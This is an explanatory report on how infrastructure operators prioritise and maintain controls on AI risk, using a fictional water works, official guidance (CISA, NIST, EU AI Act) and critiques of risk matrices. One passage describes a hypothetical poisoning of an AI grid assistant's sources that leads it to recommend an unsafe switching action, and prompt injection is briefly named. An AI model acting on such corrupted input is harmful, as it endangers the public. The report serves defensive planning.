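# How operators of safety-critical systems prioritise, choose and maintain controls on AI risk

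## The decisions operators face

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or cut off an essential service, such as a power grid, water works, chemical plant, hospital or railway. The organisations that run these systems, called operators, have automated them for decades with conventional software, which follows rules that engineers wrote. Many operators are now adding artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine-learning models, which derive their behaviour from data. They have to decide which of the new risks to treat first, which controls to install, and how to keep those controls working in later years.

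*SoK*, a review of research on AI security (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), applies the related term "critical infrastructure" to energy, water, transport, communications, healthcare and financial services, because disrupting them would significantly affect public safety, the economy, national security or essential services. The term therefore covers banks, although a fault in a bank's software seldom injures anyone. *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), notes that a failed model at a bank might cause a needless fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility might cut off power or water.

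Pendleton and colleagues argue more broadly that infrastructure is coming to depend on AI faster than anyone is building safeguards. AI also depends on infrastructure, since it needs data centres, which need power, water and telecommunications. They also expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to intervene or reverse course. Their precedent is the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they still struggle with. This is a forecast by policy analysts, and the precedent concerns connectivity rather than AI. But it gives operators a reason to decide early, because the AI will be hard to remove once a plant has lost the people who could run it by hand.

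### Who answers for the plant

Unlike an AI developer, an operator usually can't inspect, retrain or withdraw the model it uses. The most detailed official guidance for operators is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), other US agencies and partners in six other countries. It describes three ways to obtain an AI system: buy one, have a vendor adapt one, or build one in house. Only building in house gives the operator complete control over the design. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work.

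Operators do not always know what technology is in the systems they buy. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson et al., 2025) collected 247 examples of industrial AI in Britain. For computer-vision systems, 23.5% of the answers about the underlying technology were "don't know". The researchers suspect that firms buy complete camera systems without realising they contain a neural network. However, respondents' knowledge of AI varied widely, so some of those answers may reflect gaps in the respondent's own knowledge rather than the firm's.

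Testing is harder for operators too. Thapa and colleagues point out that AI-security researchers often assume a transparent model, a controlled test environment and offline evaluation. A plant runs continuously, which leaves only short windows for tests. Its equipment may be old, and the vendor may control the model.

Operators remain responsible for the safety of an AI component even when the vendor knows more about it. A 2024 framework from the US Department of Homeland Security addresses cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure operators as separate layers of one supply chain (Security Today, *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure*, 2024). Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), applies existing law to AI, so whoever creates a risk must assess it and reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable".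 CISA states: "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." An operator that cannot see inside a model can still decide what the model's output can reach, what checks that output, and what takes over when the model fails.

### Hazard, risk and control

A fictional water works illustrates the terms. It supplies a town and adds chlorine to the water to kill germs. A vendor's AI model reads the flow and water-quality sensors and recommends a chlorine dose. Control-room staff accept or change the recommendation, and a conventional controller then drives the dosing pump.

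A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to injury, damage or loss of an essential service. The main hazard at the water works is a harmful overdose, meaning water on its way to customers with enough chlorine to hurt them. Underdosing is also a hazard, because germs survive it.

Risk combines two quantities, the probability of a harmful event and the size of its consequences. CISA takes this definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A control, or mitigation, is any measure, technical or human, that makes the harmful event less likely or less severe. The water works could use several:

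- Control-room staff review each recommended dose before it takes effect. This is a form of human oversight.
- A runtime guard, which is a simple and separately verified mechanism, blocks any dose above a fixed limit.
- A separate chlorine analyser measures the water after dosing and stops the pump when the reading is too high.
- Staff switch the AI off and return to a fallback, here conventional dosing in proportion to flow.
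- Staff close the outlet to the town and warn customers, which does nothing about the overdose itself but reduces the harm.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. It is never zero. Staff can approve a bad dose, and an analyser that acts only in emergencies can be broken for months before anyone finds out. Controls can also contribute to a different hazard. If the pump stays off for long after the analyser stops it, the works sends out water without enough disinfectant.

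The example is close to current research. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) trains AI controllers on a simulated network with five chlorine injection points and 17 monitoring points. The controller has to balance infection risk, breaches of the chlorine limits, the amount of chlorine used, evenness across the network and smoothness over time. The limits are only one of five objectives, and the controller can inject up to 10,000 mg/L, while the entering water carries 0.4 to 0.6 mg/L. That is reasonable in a simulator, but in a real waterworks an engineer would want something outside the model to enforce the limits. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning To Wastewater Disinfection* reports a project to test machine-learning control of wastewater disinfection at full scale.

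Fields define key terms differently, and *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), NIST's plan for guidance on trustworthy AI in infrastructure, lists harmonising those definitions among the work still to be done. "Safety" is used narrowly here to mean freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. "Security" means protection against intruders, though a security breach can still cause physical harm.

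### Where AI sits in a plant

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Engineers often describe it with the Purdue model, which arranges a plant's devices and networks in levels, from machinery at the bottom to business offices at the top. The table lists the AI uses that CISA places at each level and shows the fictional water works alongside.

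| Level | What it contains | AI uses in CISA's guidance | At the fictional water works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations | Chlorine analyser, dosing pump |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers that regulate one process | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a safe state | Controller that drives the pump |
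| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens and supervisory software | Early warning of equipment faults | Screen that shows the recommended dose |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Stores of past operating data, site management systems | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to staff | AI dosing model |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate IT | Workflow tools, language models, threat detection | Software that drafts reports |

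Predictive models are typically found at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which generate text in response to written requests, typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

The danger of a failure depends on both the level and whether the AI advises or acts. CISA calls systems that advise "passive" and systems that act "active", and urges caution with active ones because a problem can escalate before anyone in the control room notices. Chambers and colleagues classed 21.0% of the 247 uses they collected as control of plant or equipment, a category that includes warehouse robots and quarry vehicles as well as industrial processes.

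Designers can move a system from monitoring to autonomous control in stages. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026), a proposal for reducing water losses in Jordan, starts with monitoring and alerts. The next phase adds recommendations that need approval, and the last is autonomous control under human oversight, with software functions that can close a valve or change a pump's speed. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) is more restrictive. In one of its operating schedules, a language model gives recommendations at most once an hour, and conventional controllers execute the final settings within fixed limits on how fast the settings may change.

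Advice can still cause an accident. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and vendor notices. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. A tired, rushed staff member accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. A person formally made the decision, but their approval protects the grid only if they have enough time and independent information to see that the advice is wrong. The same applies to the staff who approve chlorine doses.

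### How AI fails in a plant

CISA lists ten kinds of AI risk in operational technology and says that the list is incomplete. Several involve data. A model's quality is limited by its data, and consistent sensor data are hard to collect across scattered sites. Records of dangerous conditions are especially hard to get. The water works might have years of readings from ordinary weeks and almost none from a severe flood. Another risk is drift, a change in data or conditions after deployment that can make a model less accurate. A new water source or a replacement sensor that reads slightly higher than the old one could cause it.

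Outputs can be unreliable even without drift. Language models sometimes fabricate plausible but false information, and CISA concludes that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Opacity makes these errors slower to fix. After a bad recommendation, staff at the water works may be unable to tell whether a faulty sensor, drift or a vendor's update caused it, so they cannot know when it is safe to switch the model back on. Some research tools are designed to explain a model's decisions, but CISA considers it an open question whether they are adequate for OT.

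Other failures arise from how staff respond to the AI. False alarms cause needless shutdowns and distract people from real trouble. Where true faults are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, which is why CISA tells operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones. People who rely on the AI may also miss whatever it misses, and they lose the skill of running the equipment by hand. A fallback such as "return to manual dosing" is therefore a poor control if nobody on shift has done it for a year.

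Cyber attackers can manipulate the data, the model or the software around it. An attacker who falsified the sensor readings at the water works would not need to break into the pump controller, because the model would recommend the wrong dose. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. Even without an attacker, AI makes a plant more complex, adding components and connections that create new ways for the whole system to fail. The two remaining entries on the list are difficulty connecting AI to older equipment and difficulty meeting regulations, for instance when a regulator wants an audit trail that the AI cannot supply.

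An operator can use CISA's list as a checklist, but it doesn't help in deciding what to address first. It gives no frequencies for its ten entries, and they overlap, so one accident can fall under three of them. For example, a replacement sensor might cause drift, the drift might cause an excessive dose, and overconfident staff might then approve that dose.

### Rank, choose, maintain

Operators first have to rank the risks. The water works has a limited budget and must compare an overdose that may be very unlikely with smaller problems that happen every month. It can also overlook a risk entirely. CISA's worked example, an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, lists only the risk that the company might replace equipment too early. The AI could also miss a failure, and the generator would then break down in service.

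Next the operator must choose controls. Adding more does not always increase protection. If the runtime guard and the AI rely on the same sensor, a fault in that sensor can make both fail. Controls also cost money and require attention, and some interrupt the service they are meant to protect.

Operators face the third decision, how to maintain the controls, for as long as the controls are in use. Analysers lose calibration, vendors update models and experienced staff retire, so controls that were adequate when installed can become inadequate even if no one decides to change them.

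Several kinds of evidence bear on these decisions, and none is sufficient alone. Guidance and law establish what authorities expect, but not that the measures work. Thapa and colleagues accept policy and practitioner documents as evidence of operators' constraints and emerging practice, but not as validation of technical mechanisms. Engineering calculations rely on assumed failure rates, so any error in those rates carries into the results. Experiments are the best way to find out whether a control causes an improvement, though they usually use simplified tasks. Operating records come from real conditions, but severe accidents are rare enough that a clean record may prove little. Surveys record what organisations say they do, and often cover only those that chose to answer. Chambers and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn, so their 21.0% describes the examples they received and not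 British industry. Accident investigations can trace in detail how several controls failed together, but they seldom count the occasions on which the same controls worked. Much of the strongest evidence comes from medicine, road vehicles and automation without AI, and how far it applies to a control room depends on how similar the task, the time pressure and the consequences of a mistake are.

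## What official guidance and law ask of operators

Most official texts on AI in infrastructure are voluntary guidance. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. In the meantime, operators must still follow general safety law, such as the British duty to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable.

### The NIST framework

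Much American guidance builds on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary framework for organisations of any size in any sector. Its chapter *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the practical steps into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" establishes what the AI is for and whom it could harm, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what to do about the risks. The steps are not a checklist and do not have to be followed in a fixed order.

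In "manage", the operator first determines whether the AI achieves its intended purpose and whether deployment should proceed. The operator makes an earlier go or no-go decision at the end of "map", when it understands the setting but may have no test results. The water works would therefore decide whether to pursue an AI dosing model and, after testing one, whether to install it. NIST's *Manage*, part of an online playbook of suggested actions, cautions that AI may not be the right solution for a task and suggests considering methods with less automation or none.

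Under NIST's framework, organisations then prioritise risks by "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". The playbook's version of this sentence has "or" instead of "and", which, read literally, would let an operator rank risks by available resources alone. Neither version explains how to combine the factors. NIST suggests basing estimates of likelihood and impact on expected use, past uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. The playbook also gives priority to risks involving physical safety, legal liability, regulatory compliance, and negative impacts on people or society, so a possible overdose and a missing audit trail would both qualify.

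The operator can then mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each high-priority risk. The water works could mitigate the overdose risk with a runtime guard, or avoid it by leaving dosing to the conventional controller. It could transfer part of the financial loss to an insurer or the vendor, but transfer is a weak response to a physical hazard because insurance pays for an injury without making it less likely. NIST asks for a written record of who may accept a risk and how.

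Operators should also document residual risk, which the framework defines as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". This definition is too narrow for a plant because it leaves out the risk that a control fails. The record is meant for end users and "downstream acquirers" of the AI. An operator that buys a model is such an acquirer, so it has grounds to ask the vendor for the record. Under "measure", NIST also says that residual risk should not exceed the organisation's own tolerance and that the system should be able to fail safely, particularly outside the conditions it can handle.

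The framework then calls for ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use, and for people who understand that doing so is their job. At the water works, someone on every shift would need the authority and the means to return to conventional dosing. After deployment, a monitoring plan should cover user feedback, overrides, incident response, recovery, decommissioning and change management. It should also cover components from other companies, including pre-trained models. NIST lets each organisation decide how often to conduct reviews.

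NIST is revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards. It reports that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the institute to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those deletions would affect passages on workforce diversity but none of the "manage" steps above. An operator can reasonably use the 2023 version now, provided it expects the numbering and wording to change.

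### Versions for infrastructure

A framework written for every sector gives little guidance on specific equipment such as pumps and breakers. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a 2023 executive order that directed the federal agency responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess that sector's AI risks. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) drew on those assessments in the guidelines for operators it published in April 2024. The US Government Accountability Office later audited the assessments. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

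DHS's *Mitigating AI Risk* keeps the four functions and applies them to safety and security. It adds three groups of risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in an AI system's design or implementation. The first group applies even to a utility that has no AI, since an attacker can use AI against any plant. DHS takes its definition of safety from NIST, and it involves reducing "both the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected harms". Unexpected harms are hard to rank, because nobody can estimate the likelihood of a harm they haven't thought of. DHS calls the risks "highly contextual" and tells operators to account for their own circumstances, so operators must weigh the risks themselves.

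NIST is preparing its own version for infrastructure, called a profile. According to the concept note that Sheh and Stanley released on 7 April 2026, the profile will point operators towards specific practices and help them tell vendors what they require. The note emphasises predictable behaviour, gradual rather than sudden loss of performance, and fail-safe operation. One example is a plant-monitoring system that detects conditions outside the range in which engineers verified it. At the water works, such a feature would warn staff when river water was dirtier than any in the tests.

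The profile is also meant to give operators more confidence to deploy AI agents (programs that take actions on their own). It has no requirements yet, and in the concept note the institute was still asking for examples of use, points of confusion and gaps in existing guidance. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last updated on 30 September 2026, still lists the note. The page has that title because some US agencies now write "super intelligence" where older documents have "artificial intelligence".

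Two other drafts bear on operators. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) announces a fourth revision of the institute's main guide to securing plant equipment, open for comment from 21 September to 30 November 2026. The revision expands the guide's coverage of water, freight rail and other sectors, and its advice on equipment inventories and network monitoring. AI is not among the listed changes. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) concerns a guide for executives who divide a budget among technology risks, including those from OT and AI. Executives using it express every risk in financial, mission or reputational terms so that they can compare unlike risks. Injury isn't one of the three terms, so an operator would have to decide where it belongs.

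### What CISA and its partners recommend

CISA's December 2025 guidance on AI in OT gives operators more to act on. It advises them to ask first whether they need AI at all, or whether an established technology would be enough. The comparison should cover security, performance, complexity, cost, effects on safety, and whether the organisation can maintain the system. A fictional case of an AI that predicts generator failures sets numerical targets for success (25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness) but requires only that false alarms be "rare". An operator who copied the example would have no agreed point at which false alarms made the system unsafe.

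Testing should begin away from the live plant, where early tests can use rough simulations that are quick to repeat. Later tests should use realistic equipment outside production, including "hardware in the loop", where real devices run against a simulated process. The AI should enter production only after these tests, and testing should continue there. Operators may instead rely on the vendor's tests, in which case CISA suggests asking what assumptions the vendor made, for example about operating-system versions. Vendor tests are weaker evidence because a vendor's test bench seldom has the same ageing pumps and sensors as the plant.

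Once the AI is running, operators should set thresholds for reverting to non-AI systems when its outputs fall below performance or safety limits. CISA gives no values, but the water works might, for example, return to conventional dosing whenever measured chlorine differs from the model's forecast by more than a fixed amount for ten minutes. CISA also asks operators to put instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI in the plant's existing safety and incident procedures, where staff would look in an emergency.

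For AI that acts on equipment, CISA advises operators to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", citing safety and delay. This stops short of a ban, which would be impractical for some uses. A person can approve a chlorine dose that changes every hour, but not each action of a device that has to steady a power grid within a second. For such a device, a person can only set limits in advance and step in when it reaches them. CISA suggests something similar for AI that changes control logic, with safety thresholds or readings from other sensors determining when a person intervenes.

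Several recommendations concern the contract with the vendor. The contract should state when AI features can be switched off, "with control given to the operator". Vendors should list the software in their products, disclose where the models run, and tell customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. CISA also suggests asking whether the product works on site without a constant internet connection. The right to disable a feature is of little use if the equipment no longer runs without it. Operators can obtain these terms most easily before signing, but a small water company may not have the bargaining power to obtain them at all.

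CISA recommends continuously updating models with new plant data to improve precision. This is in tension with the rest of its advice, because every update produces a model that differs from the one the operator tested. The guidance calls for validation in simulation before deployment but does not specify how much testing a small update needs. BP, several network-security companies and Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to the document, so it reflects practical experience, but it cites no trials of these measures in working plants.

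### Should language models make safety decisions?

The document's firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. CISA warns that AI may fabricate information and may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. Other passages add that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question can produce different answers, and that the models' reasoning is hard to audit. The document also warns that AI may respond too slowly for some equipment, that its decisions may change over time, and that linking actions more tightly can let one failure set off others.

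AI has improved quickly since December 2025, at a pace Pendleton and colleagues describe as "disorienting". This weakens the objection about fabrication, because that objection depends on how often a model is wrong. On some tasks a model may well make fewer errors than a tired person at the end of a night shift, a comparison the agencies' advice does not consider.

The other objections depend much less on capability. A vendor's more capable model can still change without the operator's consent, lose its connection, or give a reason that staff cannot check. A low average error rate is also little evidence of how the model performs in the rare, poorly recorded conditions where safety decisions matter most. Better models therefore strengthen the case for using them to search manuals, draft procedures or suggest a cause for an alarm. But the water works has a simple analyser for deciding whether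 to stop the dosing pump, and can test it with a known sample. A language model would have to do better than the analyser, and general capability is not evidence that it does.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law and divides duties between "providers" and "deployers". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer uses the system. The water works would be a deployer if it bought its dosing model and a provider if it built one for itself.

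The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and its infrastructure entry as adopted in 2024 covers AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry does not mention hospitals, railways or chemical plants, though their AI may come under the Act as part of a regulated product such as a medical device.

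Even a water company may struggle to classify its system. The 2024 text defines a safety component partly as one whose failure endangers health or safety, which fits a dosing model that could cause an overdose. But the Act's explanatory recitals describe infrastructure safety components as systems that protect people or the plant but are not necessary for the plant to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. A lawyer could argue that the dosing model is not a safety component because it runs the process rather than protecting it. Amendments in 2026 included "scope clarifications", according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, so operators need the current wording. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text.

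Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout the system's life, using measures in a set order. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. They must then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate. Third, they must give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. NIST does not rank its four responses. Under Article 9, the provider of a dosing model would first restrict the doses the model can output, then add checks on its output, and only then write warnings in the manual. A provider that relied on a warning alone would have to explain why design changes and controls were not feasible. Article 9 also requires providers to reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level and to test the system against thresholds that they set themselves in advance.

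Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, operators that buy their AI must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) lists further duties to ensure data quality, monitor the system and, when a risk appears, inform those concerned and suspend use. The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces a requirement that employers inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. These duties depend heavily on the provider's instructions, so a deployer that follows poor instructions exactly may still run an unsafe plant. The duty to suspend use also presupposes a working fallback, since a town, for example, still needs water while its supplier investigates.

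None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. Duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay gives standards bodies time to write the technical standards that will explain how providers can comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Providers and deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems.

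As adopted, the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system already in service when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline. A private utility could therefore install a model before December 2027 and not have to follow these rules until it significantly changed the design, even though the physical hazard would be the same as if it had installed the model later.

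### Sector regulators and the remaining gaps

Sector regulators can be more specific because they know the equipment and the firms. In its 2025 guidance on the ethical use of AI, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, asks energy companies to ensure that their AI is safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. The guidance supplements the companies' existing legal duties but does not add new ones.

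Banking guidance goes further towards a method for ranking AI systems by risk. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has written a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). It covers human oversight, vendor risk, resilience, monitoring and testing, and includes an illustrative method for sorting AI systems into risk tiers. Banks have good reason to prepare for examiners' questions even where no rule requires it. But the framework deals with activities such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, where mistakes can often be reversed. A water company could also use tiers, but it would need its own criteria for injury and loss of supply.

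The table compares the main texts on ranking and repeat testing.

| Text | Force in December 2026 | How to rank risks | When to test or review again |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Voluntary, under revision | By impact, likelihood and available resources or methods | Regularly, with the review frequency left to the organisation |
| CISA guidance | Voluntary | No method beyond comparing risks and benefits | "Regularly" or "continuously" |
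| EU AI Act, Article 9 (providers) | Binding, not yet applicable | Estimate and evaluate risks, with no formula | Regular review throughout the system's life |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (deployers) | Binding, not yet applicable | No method | Monitor according to the provider's instructions |

Pendleton and colleagues partly blame the shortage of American safeguards on "antiregulation reflexes" and the wish to stay ahead in technology. Politics cannot fully explain it, since the EU's binding law has no formula or test interval either. A single test interval would suit few plants. A sensor in dirty river water needs checking more often than the same sensor in a clean tank, and a monthly test that is easy at one site may require a shutdown at another.

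The texts in the table leave the water works to decide how often to test its emergency analyser and which risk to address first. It could follow all of them and test once a month or once every three years. It could also put the overdose first because people might die, or the false alarms first because they happen every week. It would also have to decide for itself which vendor updates call for a full retest. The US Food and Drug Administration has written rules on that question for medical devices.

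## How risks are ranked

An operator that has to supply its own ranking method usually uses the tools it already applies to pumps and pipelines. The most familiar are the risk register, a list of events that could go wrong, and the risk matrix, a coloured grid for sorting that list. Both take little effort to use, but critics have shown that the matrix can put risks in the wrong order. The alternatives need either better numbers than most operators have or a different way of thinking about accidents.

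### The register and the matrix

JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), an article in a petroleum engineers' magazine, describes how oil companies build a risk register. The company first decides how many bands and colours its matrix will have. Staff then usually meet contractors and partners to list the possible events and estimate the probability and consequence of each. They place each event in a cell of the matrix, rank the events by cell, and record the results in the register.

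A risk matrix has likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, each axis typically has three to eight bands. Five by five is the most common size in the oil industry. Green usually means that a risk is acceptable, yellow that staff should monitor it and reduce it if possible, and red that they must act. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) notes that the World Health Organization, Australia and the Canadian province of Alberta have adopted matrices for drinking-water safety.

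The fictional water works might fill in a three-by-three matrix like this:

| Event | Likelihood | Severity | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chlorine overdose reaches customers | Rare (once in 1,000 years) | Catastrophic | Yellow |
| Water leaves without enough disinfectant | Rare (once in 20 years) | Serious | Green |
| False alarm interrupts dosing | Frequent (20 a year) | Minor | Yellow |
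| Regulator asks for an audit trail the AI cannot supply | Occasional (once in 2 years) | Minor | Green |

The overdose and the false alarms both came out yellow, so the works still can't tell which to deal with first. Ties like this are common because the bands are wide. Where the axes have numbers, each band typically covers a factor of ten, so two risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100. The ministry therefore recommends the matrix for a first, coarse sift. It warns against using a matrix as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues, such as an overdose.

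### When the matrix gets the order wrong

A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose the line between two likelihood bands is at 0.1 events a year, and the middle cost band runs from $1m to $10m. One risk occurs 0.09 times a year and costs $9m each time, an average of $0.81m a year. Another occurs 0.11 times a year and costs $1.1m each time, an average of $0.12m a year. Both are in the middle cost band, but only the second is in the higher likelihood band, so it ranks higher even though the first costs nearly seven times as much a year on average.

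In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) used mathematical analysis to find that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. He also found that matrices are "worse than useless" when severe events are rare and mild ones common.

A two-by-two matrix shows why. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 dividing low from high, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.3 has frequency 0.45. Both are low, so the hazard is rated "low", and its risk is 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135. A hazard with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15. Its high severity makes it "medium", but its risk is only 0.09. Every medium hazard in this example has a smaller risk than every low one, so an operator deciding which of the two to treat first would do better to choose at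 random than to follow the matrix.

Safety work tends to make severe accidents rarer than minor ones, because operators put most effort into preventing the worst. Vatanpour and colleagues used Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit to test whether a risk matrix would misrank risks with this pattern. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), and the matrix's "low" colour covered a thousandfold range of risk, but the real infections were still ranked in the right order. A reversal appeared only after the researchers added four artificial data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that matrices should "inform, but not drive" decisions.

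That result is only partly reassuring for a plant, because the frequencies in the blood data spanned about six orders of magnitude, and a matrix easily separates risks that far apart. Reversals are more likely among risks of similar size, which are the ones an operator most needs help ranking. The researchers did not use drinking water as their test case because its monitoring data reveal little about illness and outbreaks are rare in rich countries.

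Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel made a harsher case in 2013, in the conference paper that JPT summarises. They reviewed 30 petroleum-engineering papers that recommended and demonstrated risk matrices. Most gave the worst band the highest score, but five gave it the lowest, and that arbitrary choice can change the ranking. For example, a company might multiply likelihood by severity on five-point scales. If high scores are bad, an event with the highest likelihood and lowest severity scores 5 × 1 = 5 and ranks below an event in the middle of both scales, which scores 3 × 3 = 9. If the company reverses both scales, the events still score 5 and 9, but low scores are now bad, so the first event ranks above the second.

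The three engineers also found that small changes in the band boundaries could greatly change a risk's rank. In one scheme the top band started at $20m, so a $20m loss scored the same as a $50bn one, which is roughly what BP lost from its 2010 Gulf of Mexico blowout. They found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. Their sample came from papers promoting matrices in one industry, so it does not show how often ordinary company registers contain these faults.

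People can also manipulate a risk matrix. The Ministry of Defence warns about "accident splitting", in which an analyst divides one event into several that each look less likely. If the water works expected 0.12 dosing faults a year, it could list sensor errors, vendor updates and cyber attacks separately at 0.04 each, and all three would fall below a threshold of 0.1. AI makes this easy to do by accident, because a single bad output can have many causes. The ministry also notes that experts who know the matrix may lean towards estimates that attract less scrutiny from management.

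Defenders of risk matrices mostly accept these faults. Talbot (2018) argues that matrices promote discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating, and that they keep a workshop on track and produce timely results. In a separate reply to the critics, Talbot objects that they study the matrix apart from the inputs people bring to it. He compares this to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which does not show how patients use the drug. Practitioners made much the same argument to Bratvold when he presented the paper. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, he answered that using matrices means "having the wrong conversation".

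The defence is a persuasive argument for holding the meeting but a much weaker one for using the matrix. If someone at the water works mentions that the AI and the runtime guard share a sensor, the meeting has been useful whatever colour the overdose is given on the matrix. But staff could have the same discussion over a plain list with a range of estimates beside each event. How people read matrices is partly a question for experiments. Some researchers have also tried to improve the matrices. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), for example, derives public warnings from probabilistic forecasts so that forecasters can check the warnings against what happened.

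### Expected loss

The simplest way to avoid bands is to calculate expected loss, which is the probability of an event in a year times its cost. The critics judge matrices against this standard.

To calculate the expected loss from an overdose, the water works needs money values for death and illness. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, which British inspectors use, gives these values in 2003 prices: £1,336,800 for a death, £193,100 for a permanently incapacitating illness and £530 for a minor one. If an overdose would kill two people, permanently disable 20 and make 1,000 briefly ill, the total loss would be about £7.07m. At one overdose in 1,000 years, the expected loss is about £7,100 a year. If there are 20 false alarms a year and each costs £200, their expected loss is £4,000 a year.

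This breaks the tie and narrowly puts the overdose first. If the true frequency is one in 2,000 years, the figure for the overdose falls to about £3,500 and the false alarms rank above it. Nobody at the works could tell from experience which of those two frequencies is correct. HSE notes that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences, and those are the events for which the calculation matters most.

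Expected loss also ranks a rare catastrophe equal to frequent small losses with the same average. The works can pay for false alarms out of its annual budget, but it may not survive an overdose. HSE observes that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

Severity scores involve judgement too. The blood study gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and Epstein–Barr virus a severity of 100, but Epstein–Barr was so common among donors that its calculated risk was 90, against 0.1 for HIV. Whether that order is right depends on how many mild infections are as bad as one severe infection, which cannot be determined from frequency data.

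### Tolerability limits

British regulators also set an upper limit on risk, which a low average cannot offset. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to accept it. A risk in the middle region is tolerable if the operator has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A risk in the bottom region is "broadly acceptable", and regulators would not usually ask for further reductions, although the operator still has a legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures.

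The upper limit on an individual's risk of death is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. For both groups, a risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. HSE calls these figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and says the upper limits "rarely bite" because most British industries do much better.

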